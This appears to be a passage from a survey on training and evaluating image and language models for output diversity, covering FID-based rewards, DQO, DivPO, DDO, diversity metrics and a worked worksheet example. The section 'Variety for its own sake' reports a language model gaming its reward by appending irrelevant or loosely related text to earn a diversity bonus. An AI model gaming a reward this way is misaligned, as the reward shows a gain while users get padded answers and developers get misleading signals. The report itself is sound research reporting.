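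In *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards*, Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis (2026) calculate each image's effect on FID by leaving that image out. An image earns a positive reward if FID would be worse without it. They keep running averages of the generator's feature statistics, because a single batch is too small to give reliable ones, and they ignore correlations between features to save time. They add this reward to two per-image rewards, CLIP for matching the prompt and HPS for human preference.

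Baran and colleagues trained LlamaGen-L, a model that generates pictures token by token, on ImageNet classes. FID fell from 4.64 to 3.83, while recall, which is roughly the share of real photographs that fall within the range of the generated pictures, stayed at 0.63. An existing method, AR-GRPO, which used the same per-image rewards but no FID reward, ended with an FID of 6.37 and a recall of 0.56. But Baran and colleagues' method also includes an entropy bonus, which AR-GRPO lacks. Their other experiments help to separate the effects of the FID reward and the entropy bonus. The table gives the FID after training.

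| Rewards | No entropy bonus | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and HPS | 6.37 | 6.21 |
| CLIP, HPS and FID | 4.96 | 3.83 |

The paper describes the 6.21 run only as leaving out the FID reward, so that run presumably kept the entropy bonus. The FID reward made the larger difference, but the model trained without the entropy bonus still ended up further from real photographs than it was before training.

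The KL penalty mattered even more. When Baran and colleagues removed it but kept all the rewards and the entropy bonus, FID rose to 10.14. When FID was the only reward, removing the penalty lowered FID slightly, from 4.07 to 3.97. This fits the theory, because the FID reward fades as the generated statistics approach the real ones, while the per-image rewards keep pushing the model towards high-scoring images. The KL penalty is therefore still needed when a distributional reward is added to a preference reward.

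A lower FID doesn't guarantee better coverage either. For the smaller LlamaGen-B, FID improved from 7.06 to 6.31 while recall fell from 0.61 to 0.54. Precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that look like real ones, rose from 0.74 to 0.82, so better quality may have outweighed the lost coverage in the FID score.

FID also pools pictures from all the classes, so it doesn't separately measure how much the pictures for one prompt vary. To measure this, Baran and colleagues generated eight pictures per class with LlamaGen-L and applied two measures of visual difference. Their method left the variety within each class unchanged from before training (0.53 and 0.73), while AR-GRPO scored slightly lower (0.49 and 0.72).

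### Replacing part of a large set

In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate how a small group of pictures affects FID. They start with 5,000 generated pictures, balanced across the ImageNet classes, then replace 50 with new pictures of the same classes and recalculate FID. All 50 new pictures receive the same reward, which is higher when FID is lower. After a batch of replacements, they train the model on the best quarter. They regenerate the full set every ten steps so that it reflects the current model.

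Sharing a reward across a group makes the feedback less precise, since one poor picture in a group of 50 gets the same credit as the 49 good ones. Groups of 50 worked better than groups of 100 or 200. Calculating the reward takes only about 8% of the time for each training step.

With this reward, the FID of the image model SiT-XL/2 fell from 8.30 to 5.77 in 450 steps. Li and colleagues also trained the model on ImageReward, a per-image reward model built from human preferences, and FID rose to 34.26. The resulting pictures had strange rainbow patterns and little variety.

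That contrast exaggerates the advantage of the distributional reward. ImageReward scores how well a picture suits a text prompt, here "an image of" followed by the class name, and isn't designed to reward resemblance to ImageNet photographs. Training on the FID reward directly optimises the measure used in the comparison. Li and colleagues also trained both versions until their rewards stopped rising, and their listed settings give the KL penalty a weight of zero. If the ImageReward run used the same settings, it had no penalty for moving away from the original model. The result is good evidence that unrestrained training on a per-image reward can ruin a generator, but it doesn't show how much variety is lost in ordinary preference training.

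Other measures support the improvement over the original model. The distance between generated pictures and real photographs, measured with features from a different network, DINOv2, fell 28%, from 230 to 165. Precision rose from 0.698 to 0.729, and the pictures were clearly more realistic. The evidence on coverage is mixed. Recall fell from 0.753 to 0.726, but the share of real photographs with a generated picture close by rose from 0.870 to 0.895, so the model seems to have kept most of its variety.

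The improvement also depended on how the model generates images. SiT can add fresh noise at each denoising step or follow a fixed path from the initial noise. Li and colleagues trained it with fresh noise and found negligible gains when it generated images with the faster fixed path. To avoid this mismatch, they used the FID reward to choose how to average eight saved versions of another model, EDM2. This method works with the fixed path, but the gains were small. FID fell from 3.74 to 3.52 for one size of the model and from 2.57 to 2.52 for a larger one.

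### A diversity bonus for text

Language models usually have no collection of real answers to match for each prompt, so researchers reward differences among the model's own answers. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* introduces a method called DQO, which draws k answers to a prompt and turns each into a vector that represents its meaning. It then maximises, with a KL penalty,

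r(x, y₁) + … + r(x, yₖ) + α · log det(L + I)

Here r is a quality reward, α sets the weight of the diversity bonus, and L is a table of the similarities between the answers. The determinant, det, grows as the vectors point in more varied directions. The identity matrix I adds 1 to each diagonal entry of L. Without it, even one repeated answer would make the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity.

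DQO gives each answer a bonus equal to the whole group's bonus minus the bonus the group would get without that answer. Suppose three of four answers have the same meaning and the fourth is unrelated. With α = 1, the fourth gets a bonus of 0.69 and each of the others gets 0.29. If all four were unrelated, each would get 0.69. As with the Simpson reward, an answer's bonus depends on what else the model produces.

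In a small test, models each gave 100 answers when asked to recommend a city to visit. A model trained with GRPO on quality alone named Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. A version of DQO that rewarded the average distance between pairs of answers named four cities, with New Orleans and Asheville making up 85% of its answers. The determinant version named 11 cities, but seven of them appeared only once. The Simpson diversity indices were 0.06, 0.62 and 0.71, respectively. The determinant version named Tokyo only once, so its diversity bonus nearly eliminated the answer that was most common under quality-only training.

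The larger experiments used small language models. The table compares training on quality alone with DQO on instructions from the Dolly dataset and math problems from GSM8K. Quality is a reward model's score on Dolly and the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K. "Variety" is one minus a measure of shared wording among ten answers.

| Task | Training | One answer | Best of ten | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
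| Dolly | Quality only (PPO) | 5.65 | 8.39 | 0.49 |
| Dolly | DQO | 5.92 | 8.74 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K | Quality only (GRPO) | 76.8% | 87.9% | 0.21 |
| GSM8K | DQO | 76.3% | 91.2% | 0.31 |

On GSM8K, the bonus barely lowered accuracy on a single attempt and increased the number of problems solved within ten attempts. In a small human study covering all four of the paper's tasks, people rated DQO's answers as more diverse on 17 of 18 prompts and equally diverse on the other. The small gain in single-answer quality on Dolly is less certain, because another table in the paper lists 6.56 instead of 5.92 for the same setting, a difference larger than the reported gain over PPO.

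More varied wording did not always help find correct answers. A method that gives extra reward to unlikely answers scored highest for variety on GSM8K (0.59), but it solved only 80.4% of problems in ten attempts. Another method, which adds an entropy bonus, scored only 0.25 for variety and solved 92.6%, slightly more than DQO. A larger α raised DQO's solve rate to 93.3%, so the ranking depends on the settings as well as the form of the bonus.

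### Variety for its own sake

DQO also gives an example of reward gaming. In an earlier version for GSM8K, the quality reward checked only whether the final answer was correct. The model learned to solve the problem, which earned this reward, and then add irrelevant text, which increased the diversity bonus. In one example, it correctly counted a person's coins, then added an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of 5.

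The researchers tried to prevent this by multiplying the bonus by the similarity between the answer and the prompt. The model then added text that was only superficially related to the prompt. For example, after calculating how long Bobby spends on lunch and breaks, it added a problem about walking Bobby's dog. The final version uses a reward model that judges the whole response, and the paper reports no such gaming. But this brings a learned per-output reward back into training, along with any mistakes it makes.

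The bonus can lower quality even when the reward model processes all of the text. Reducing the weight of the identity matrix from 1 to 0.1 makes the bonus much more sensitive to repetition. On Dolly, variety rose from 0.54 to 0.86, while the quality of single answers fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

FID is partly protected against this because it includes a target. Once generated pictures vary more than real ones, the reward starts to favour typical pictures. A diversity bonus has no such turning point, so only the quality reward and the KL penalty limit it. But a target also fixes which balance counts as correct. If 94% of the real photographs of doctors show men, FID will favour about the same split in the generated ones, whatever users would prefer. DQO's embedding model similarly determines which differences in meaning count and how much.

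### Changing which pairs the model sees

A developer can also use a computed score to select pairs for ordinary preference training. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO) does this by pairing an unusual high-reward answer with a typical low-reward one. According to *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, DivPO measures how unusual an answer is using features such as its word counts or its probability under the model.

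The choice of pairs can have a large effect even when quality doesn't differ. Suppose the 94/6 model draws ten equally good pictures, and five get high rewards and five get low ones by chance. The selection rule takes the rarer gender from the high-reward group as the winner and the more common gender from the low-reward group as the loser. A woman then wins 99.5% of the pairs that show both genders, compared with half if the pairs were random.

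The labels are still pairwise. As with mDPO and PopAlign, the selection of winning and losing outputs pushes the model towards variety, and it can push it too far. If all the pairs come from the original model, DPO's optimum at β = 1 is about 92% women, so the pairs, like the Simpson reward, need updating as the model changes.

### Labels that aim for a split

DivPO still labels one output in each pair the winner and the other the loser. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO), which replaces some of these labels with a probability chosen to produce a particular split. DDO is designed for language-model agents, which complete a task through a series of actions.

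To build the training data, Ko and colleagues take a successful attempt and return to a point in the middle. A much larger expert model suggests different next actions and plays each of them to the end, and the environment reports whether the attempt succeeded. When a successful action meets a failed one, the loss is the same as in DPO. For two successful actions, DDO first calculates a target split in which each action's share is proportional to

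(its share among the successful actions in the reference model)^α

With α = 1, the reference split doesn't change, and with α = 0, all successful actions become equally likely. The usual setting, α = 0.5, turns a 94/6 split into about 80/20.

DDO then calculates the label that will produce this split. As the first section explained, a 50/50 label leaves the reference split unchanged. At β = 0.1, moving from 94/6 to 80/20 requires a label that gives the rarer action a 53% chance of winning. The label can stay fixed during training, because the loss is lowest when the model reaches the 80/20 split and rises if the model overshoots it. So pairwise labels can specify a distribution if somebody calculates them from the model's own probabilities, but a rater who sees two equally good actions can't know that the label should be 53%.

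Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of simple games, BabyAI and BabaIsAI, and on a simulated online shop, WebShop. They compared DDO with several methods on the same branching data, including two versions of DivPO adapted to agents. Coverage in the table is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of valid attempts. All figures are averages over the three environments.

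| Method | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (reference model) | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DivPO, by frequency | 67% | 0.32 |
| DivPO, by probability | 69% | 0.33 |
| DDO | 76% | 0.40 |

DDO did best on both measures, but coverage rises when a model succeeds more often, even if its successes are no more varied. Dividing coverage by the success rate gives roughly 0.55 distinct strategies per success for the reference model, 0.53 for DDO and 0.46 for DPO. DDO therefore seems to have kept the variety that DPO lost, and to have gained coverage over the reference model by succeeding more often. The two DivPO versions barely improved on DPO, but this is only weak evidence against DivPO, because choosing among a few actions in a game is very different from choosing among many complete stories.

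Averaged over BabyAI and BabaIsAI, the branching data raised DPO's success rate from 77% to 89% and its coverage from 0.37 to about 0.41. Replacing DPO with DDO on the same data raised these figures to about 96% and 0.50. On BabyAI, making all successful actions equally likely (α = 0) gave 87% success and a coverage of 0.48, lower than the 92% and 0.52 for α = 0.5.

Raising DPO's sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 also recovered much of its lost coverage without further training. Coverage over the three environments rose from 0.31 to 0.39, almost the same as DDO's, while success stayed at about 67%. DDO's clearer advantage over DPO at the higher temperature was its higher success rate.

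## Evaluating a post-trained model with many samples per prompt

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) found that over 90% of 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences judged a model by a single output or by its best one. One output per prompt is enough to estimate accuracy or win rate, which are averages over outputs, but measuring a distributional property such as diversity requires several outputs for the same prompt. The evaluator then has to decide how many to draw, with which sampling settings, and which differences between them to count.

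### How many samples

If a mode has probability p, then n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, the chance of missing the mode drops below 5% at n = 59. An evaluator generally needs about 3/p samples to be 95% sure of seeing a mode at least once.

Estimating a share takes more samples than spotting a mode. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model draws men and women equally often, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the true split is 60/40, the number of pictures needed to detect the imbalance 80% of the time is

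n = (1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.6 · 0.4))² / 0.1² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% detection rate (the power). The 0.1 is the gap between 60% and 50%. The table gives the results of similar calculations.

| Aim | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| See a 5% mode at least once (95% confidence) | 59 |
| See each of four 5% modes at least once (95% confidence) | 86 |
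| See a 1% mode at least once (95% confidence) | 299 |
| Tell a 60/40 split from an even one (80% power) | 194 |
| Tell a 55/45 split from an even one (80% power) | 783 |
| Tell a 60/40 model from a 50/50 model (80% power) | 388 from each |

Large imbalances take far fewer samples to detect. Nine pictures are enough to tell a 94/6 split from an even one with 90% power. But a model with a 90/10 split produces no minority case in 43% of sets of eight pictures, and someone who sees only one such set can't tell the model from one that never draws the minority. The ten samples per prompt in NoveltyBench miss a mode with 5% probability 60% of the time, and the 16 in the Olmo study miss it 44% of the time.

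Small samples also bias the Simpson index downward. Applying the usual formula to the shares in a set of n outputs gives, on average, (n − 1)/n times the true value. A perfectly balanced model would average about 0.44 on sets of eight instead of 0.50. Calculating the share of output pairs that differ avoids this bias for any set of two or more.

### One prompt many times, or many prompts once

With a budget of 1,000 pictures, an evaluator could generate pictures of 1,000 software engineers or of one person from each of 1,000 occupations. The first option gives a precise estimate of the share of women for that prompt but no information about other occupations, such as nurses. The second gives a good estimate of the overall share of women, but with only one picture per occupation, the evaluator can't tell whether the model varies its pictures for any one occupation.

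Some common measures have the same weakness. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, point out that researchers often count distinct word sequences across all prompts. A model that has memorised one reply per prompt can score well on this count if the replies differ between prompts. FID also compares whole collections, so Arabzadeh and colleagues could not use it to score the set of pictures for a single prompt.

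The number of prompts limits how far a result generalises. Suppose the share of women varies between occupations with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. An average over ten occupations has a margin of error of about 21 points, even with unlimited pictures of each. With 100 occupations, the margin is about 6 points.

Taking few samples per prompt can therefore be sensible for comparing two models' average diversity. Two samples per prompt are enough to estimate the average Simpson index. NoveltyBench, which uses ten samples for each of 1,100 prompts, is well suited to such comparisons. Identifying which modes are missing for a particular prompt requires the larger samples in the table.

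### What automatic measures miss

Category shares are the easiest results to interpret, but they depend on the classifier that assigns the categories. Its errors tend to make a lopsided model look more balanced. If a classifier mistakes 5% of men for women and 5% of women for men, a 94/6 split appears as roughly 90/10. An evaluator who has measured these error rates on hand-labelled pictures can correct for them. Here, subtracting 0.05 from the measured share of women (0.104) and dividing by 0.90 gives the true share, 0.06. This correction doesn't help with attributes that nobody chose to classify, so the evaluation could show perfect gender balance and miss that the model places every engineer at the same desk.

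Embedding measures don't need categories. The simplest, which the Olmo study used, is the average distance between pairs of outputs, but it can favour a model with fewer modes. Suppose one model writes stories in two genres and another in ten, each using its genres equally often. Stories in the same genre count as identical, and stories in different genres are 0.8 apart for the first model and 0.4 apart for the second. The average distance is then 0.40 for the model with two genres and 0.36 for the model with ten.

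The Vendi Score ranks these two models the other way round, at 2.0 and 4.2. To calculate it, one puts the similarities between all n outputs into a table, divides every entry by n and finds the table's eigenvalues λ. The score is

exp(−Σ λ log λ)

If the outputs fall into groups, with identical outputs within each group and no similarity between groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the outputs. An even split between two groups scores 2, and a 94/6 split scores 1.25. *The Vendi Score* (2022) therefore interprets the result as the effective number of dissimilar items.

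Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 measures of this kind more systematically in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built datasets of 10,000 items, varying only the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the categories were from one another, and checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. Several measures beat the average distance on all three tests. The best overall was Graph Entropy, which is calculated from a network built over the embeddings. Differences between categories were the hardest to detect. The same ranking of measures may not apply to sets of outputs for one prompt, which are far smaller than 10,000.

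The Vendi Score also depends on sample size. If a model tells ten unrelated stories equally often, ten samples contain about 6.5 different stories on average, so the average score can't exceed that. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) found that the usual sample sizes, below 10,000, are adequate when the similarity function relies on a limited number of features. With a Gaussian kernel, which has no such limit, the score did not converge. Two models' scores are comparable only if the evaluator used the same number of samples and the same similarity function for both.

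Albuquerque and colleagues tested the Vendi Score more directly by comparing it with human raters' choices between sets of eight pictures, excluding ties. The score agreed with the raters about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to about 80% in the roughly one-quarter of the data where the raters' counts for the two sets differed by more than four. They suggest that Inception's features are good at detecting near-copies but poor at separating the named attribute from other changes, such as a new background behind the same animal.

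An accuracy of 65% is too low to decide which of two similar sets is more varied. Averages over many prompts were more useful. When Albuquerque and colleagues ranked the five image generators by Vendi Score, none of the rankings reversed a significant result from the human study. Some differences were significant in these rankings but not in the human study, such as DALL-E 3's lead over Muse 2.2.

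Recall, which compares a model's outputs with reference data such as real photographs, can reveal a missing mode that the evaluator hadn't thought of. But it is not very sensitive to how often each mode appears, so a model that draws women 6% of the time could, with enough samples, cover the photographs of women as well as a balanced model does. Perplexity, a similar test for text, measures how improbable a set of reference texts is under the model, but it is too strict. Hashimoto and colleagues note that if a perfect model lost the ability to produce just one of the reference sentences, its perplexity would be infinite.

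### Counting distinct, acceptable answers

None of these diversity measures guarantees that the varied outputs are good. NoveltyBench therefore combines variety and quality in one score. Its prompts include "Tell me a riddle" and requests that real users sent to ChatGPT. Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names doesn't count as a new story. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and used them to train a classifier that sorts each model's ten answers to a prompt into groups.

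The number of groups is the model's distinct score. A second score, utility, imagines a user who reads the answers in order and has an 80% chance of asking for another after each one:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · uᵢ, summed over the answers that are new

Here p is 0.8, k is 10, and uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, based on a reward model. Answers that repeat an earlier one add nothing to the score.

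Models can rank differently on the two scores. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest distinct score of the 20 models, 6.7 out of 10, but a utility of only 2.8. Gemma 2 2B had slightly fewer distinct answers (5.7) and the highest utility (4.6). GPT-4o had a distinct score of 2.9 and a utility of 3.3. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't describe current systems.

Utility still doesn't enforce a minimum quality. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times has a utility of 2.2, which is lower than the utility of 3 for a model that gives ten different answers of quality 3. Someone who would never use an answer of quality 3 should exclude such answers before counting.

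The classifier is another weak point. Zhang and colleagues report its accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix. If it had a 20% chance of wrongly separating two equivalent answers, independently each time, ten equivalent answers would count as about two distinct ones. Its actual errors are probably less regular, but a model whose wording confuses the classifier could gain several tenths of a point without offering users anything new.

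Arabzadeh and colleagues tried a similar approach for images, also borrowed from search engine research. Their measure scores each image for relevance and lowers the score if the image resembles one the viewer has already seen. On real users' prompts, it matched raters' choices between sets of images up to 63.1% of the time. Without the penalty for similarity, the figure was 61.5%, so most of the agreement came from relevance.

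The results also depend on how the evaluator asks for more answers. NoveltyBench's main test draws each answer in a fresh conversation. When Zhang and colleagues instead kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models gave answers about as varied as the eight researchers' own. They acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't establish how much variety users want. One person asked repeatedly for the best car will probably keep naming the same one, while a crowd will name many.

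### Better diversity scores, the same mathematics problems

Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, give a clear example of diversity scores improving while the variety that matters stays almost the same. They compared AI-written mathematics problems and essay feedback with human work, including 1,477 practice problems from a school curriculum. They measured diversity only among acceptable outputs, which for mathematics meant problems that were understandable, solvable and relevant to the unit. They also labelled each problem by what the student had to do, such as compute a value, construct a graph or find the mistake in someone's reasoning.

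About 49% of the human-written problems asked students to compute something, compared with 81% of those AI models wrote from an ordinary prompt. About 96% of the models' problems asked students to compute or construct something.

Tan and colleagues then trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the human examples. One version learned by imitation, and another used DPO with human texts as winners and the model's own texts as losers. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which rises when outputs share word sequences, and with the average similarity of the outputs' embeddings. Over both tasks, imitation lowered Self-BLEU by 12.6% and embedding similarity by 20.6%, while DPO lowered them by 10.9% and 16.0%. For Llama's mathematics problems, DPO cut Self-BLEU from 0.77 to 0.49, about three-quarters of the way to the human level of 0.39. However, "compute" and "construct" problems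 still made up 96% of the acceptable problems after training, and the other seven types made up 4%.

This result is surprising for DPO because the previous sections showed that training on varied winners and narrow losers can make a model more varied. One likely reason is that human and AI texts also differ in style. DPO can satisfy nearly all of its labels by learning the style, which leaves little training signal to change the type of problem. Tan and colleagues observed this in the feedback task, where the training loss collapsed almost immediately. Quality also fell, with only 76% of Llama's mathematics problems solvable after DPO.

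Prompts that asked for varied outputs did somewhat better, reducing the share of "compute" problems from 81% to 64%, still well above the human share. However, Gemini 3.5 Flash's problems were already about as varied as the human ones by embedding similarity (0.34 and 0.35). Some of the apparent variety came from changing the numbers and names. Replacing these with placeholders removed between a quarter and a half of the leading models' improvement in Self-BLEU on mathematics.

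An AI judge assigned the problem types, and people agreed with 88% of its labels in a sample of 100 problems. The 12% disagreement rate is three times the 4% share of the rarer types, so the exact size of that share is uncertain. But the same judge labelled the human problems, and labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 49% and 81%.

### Asking about groups separately or side by side

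Evaluators can also test a model's preferences by asking it to judge people from different groups, but the format of the question can change the result completely. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave 19 language models the same test material in two formats. For example, in one format they asked whether a school should hire Mary for a mathematics teaching job, and asked the same about James in a separate conversation. In the other, they asked which of the two the school should hire. The questions contain no information that would justify preferring either person.

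The researchers generated 25 answers to each question and showed the side-by-side options in both orders. They measured preference with a parity gap, which is 0 when the model treats both groups alike and 1 or −1 when it always favours the same one. On a test in which each scenario offers somebody an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of about 0 with separate questions and 0.77 with side-by-side questions, where it chose the woman about 88% of the time. Side-by-side questions produced larger gaps for most models and tests. The direction of the gap varied, as models often favoured women for advantages but attributed toxic statements mostly to men.

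The two results are compatible. A model that answers yes to every plausible candidate shows no gap between them when each is presented separately. A forced choice can turn a slight preference for one candidate into a large gap, much as it does with human raters. The difference between the formats disappeared when the question contained enough information to determine the answer.

Asking the models to reason step by step widened the side-by-side gaps. On one stereotype test, OSS-120B's gap was 0.77 with reasoning and 0.00 without it. Asking for a random choice helped some models but not others. On another stereotype test, it reduced OSS-120B's gap from 0.65 to 0.03, but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 0.61 to 0.59.

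Marcuzzi and colleagues also added the option "prefer not to answer" and report that it only marginally affected models' preferences when they did choose. Their figures support this for some tests but not for BBQ, a widely used one. On BBQ, models declined to answer 80–99.7% of the side-by-side questions, and the gap among the remaining answers shrank by more than five percentage points for nine of the ten main models. An evaluation should report both how often a model declines and what it chooses otherwise.

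The researchers recommend side-by-side questions for finding hidden biases, and separate questions for real applications where possible. Neither format measures the mix in a model's open-ended outputs. A model could choose the woman in most forced choices and still write mostly about male engineers when the prompt doesn't mention gender. To measure that mix, an evaluator has to generate the stories and count how many are about men and how many are about women.

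### HUSE: human ratings and model probabilities

An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities directly doesn't need repeated sampling. Hashimoto and colleagues used these probabilities in 2019 to combine quality and diversity in one score, called HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation). The ideal score is twice the error rate of the best possible classifier at telling human texts from model texts, given equal numbers of each. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical, because the classifier can do no better than chance, and 0 if they have no texts in common.

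A human judge would be a poor classifier here. Suppose people write ten good stories equally often, and a model always writes one of them. That story looks human, so a judge who doesn't know the model's probabilities can only guess, and the model scores a perfect 1. The best classifier uses those probabilities, so it attributes the nine stories the model never writes to people and the remaining one to the model. It is wrong only when a person wrote that remaining story, which happens in 5% of all cases, so the score falls to 0.10.

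Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the best classifier needs only two numbers for each text, its probability under the model and its probability among human texts. The model supplies the first. To estimate the second, they asked 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each text was. On Reddit comments, the average rating correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred. They trained a simple classifier on these two numbers, using 100 human and 100 model texts per task.

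Running the classifier on the human ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. The diversity score is

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

so it falls when knowing the model's probabilities makes the texts easier to tell apart. The table shows what happened when the researchers lowered the sampling temperature.

| Task | Temperature | Quality | Diversity | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
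| Summaries | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Dialogue | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Dialogue | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Lowering the temperature greatly improved the model according to human judgments alone. But its HUSE score showed that it had become less like the human distribution overall, because it lost more variety than it gained in quality.

HUSE needs about 4,000 ratings per task, and it works only when the evaluator can calculate the model's probabilities, which is difficult for many image generators. A low score proves that a model differs from people, but a better classifier might still find a difference when the score is high. HUSE also treats human texts as the target. In Tan and colleagues' study, that would mean accepting that about half of all mathematics problems should ask for a computation.

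### Two models with equal win rates

This invented example shows how an evaluator could combine these pieces. A publisher wants a language model to write mathematics worksheets and has two candidates, C and D. Teachers have compared 1,000 pairs of single problems, and each model won half. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so neither model writes much better individual problems than the other.

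Before generating anything else, the publisher decides what to measure:

- **Samples:** 100 problems for each of 20 curriculum units, or 2,000 per model. With 100 samples, a problem type with a 5% share would be absent from a unit less than 1% of the time.
- **Quality floor:** a problem must be solvable and fit the unit. The publisher reports how many fail and measures variety among the rest.
- **Attributes:** the type of task, and the real-world setting, such as shopping or sport.
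- **Target mix:** 50% "compute", 25% "construct" and 25% other types. There is no target for settings.
- **Decoding settings:** temperature 1 for both models, with one problem per request and no instruction to be varied.

The results are as follows.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Problems above the quality floor | 92% | 90% |
| Compute / construct / other | 80 / 16 / 4 | 55 / 25 / 20 |
| Problems that would have to change type to meet the target | 30% | 5% |
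| Different settings per unit | 31 | 22 |

Model D is much closer to the target mix, but C uses more settings. A single diversity score could rank either model higher, depending on how much weight it gave to settings. The publisher cares more about the type of task. If every unit had the average mix, 66% of worksheets made up of ten acceptable problems from C would contain only "compute" and "construct" problems, compared with 11% for D.

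The confidence intervals have to reflect the variation between units. If D's share of other types has a standard deviation of 12 points across the 20 units, its 95% interval is about 14–26%. Treating all 1,800 acceptable problems as independent would give 18–22%, which is far too narrow. The publisher should also compare the two models unit by unit. If the per-unit differences have a similar standard deviation, the interval for D's 16-point lead is about 10–22 points.

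The labels need checking too, because a few mistakes could change C's 4% considerably. The publisher can read all 74 of C's problems labelled as other types, plus 200 chosen at random from the rest. If all these labels are correct, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1.5% of the other labels are wrong. Correcting those would add at most 26 problems and raise C's share to 5.4%, still far below D's.

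If the publisher plans to run the product at a temperature of 0.7, it should repeat the test at that temperature. If a single word determined the type of problem, the lower temperature would cut the share of other types from 20% to about 15% for D and from 4% to about 1% for C. In real models the choice is spread over many words, so this estimate can't replace the test.
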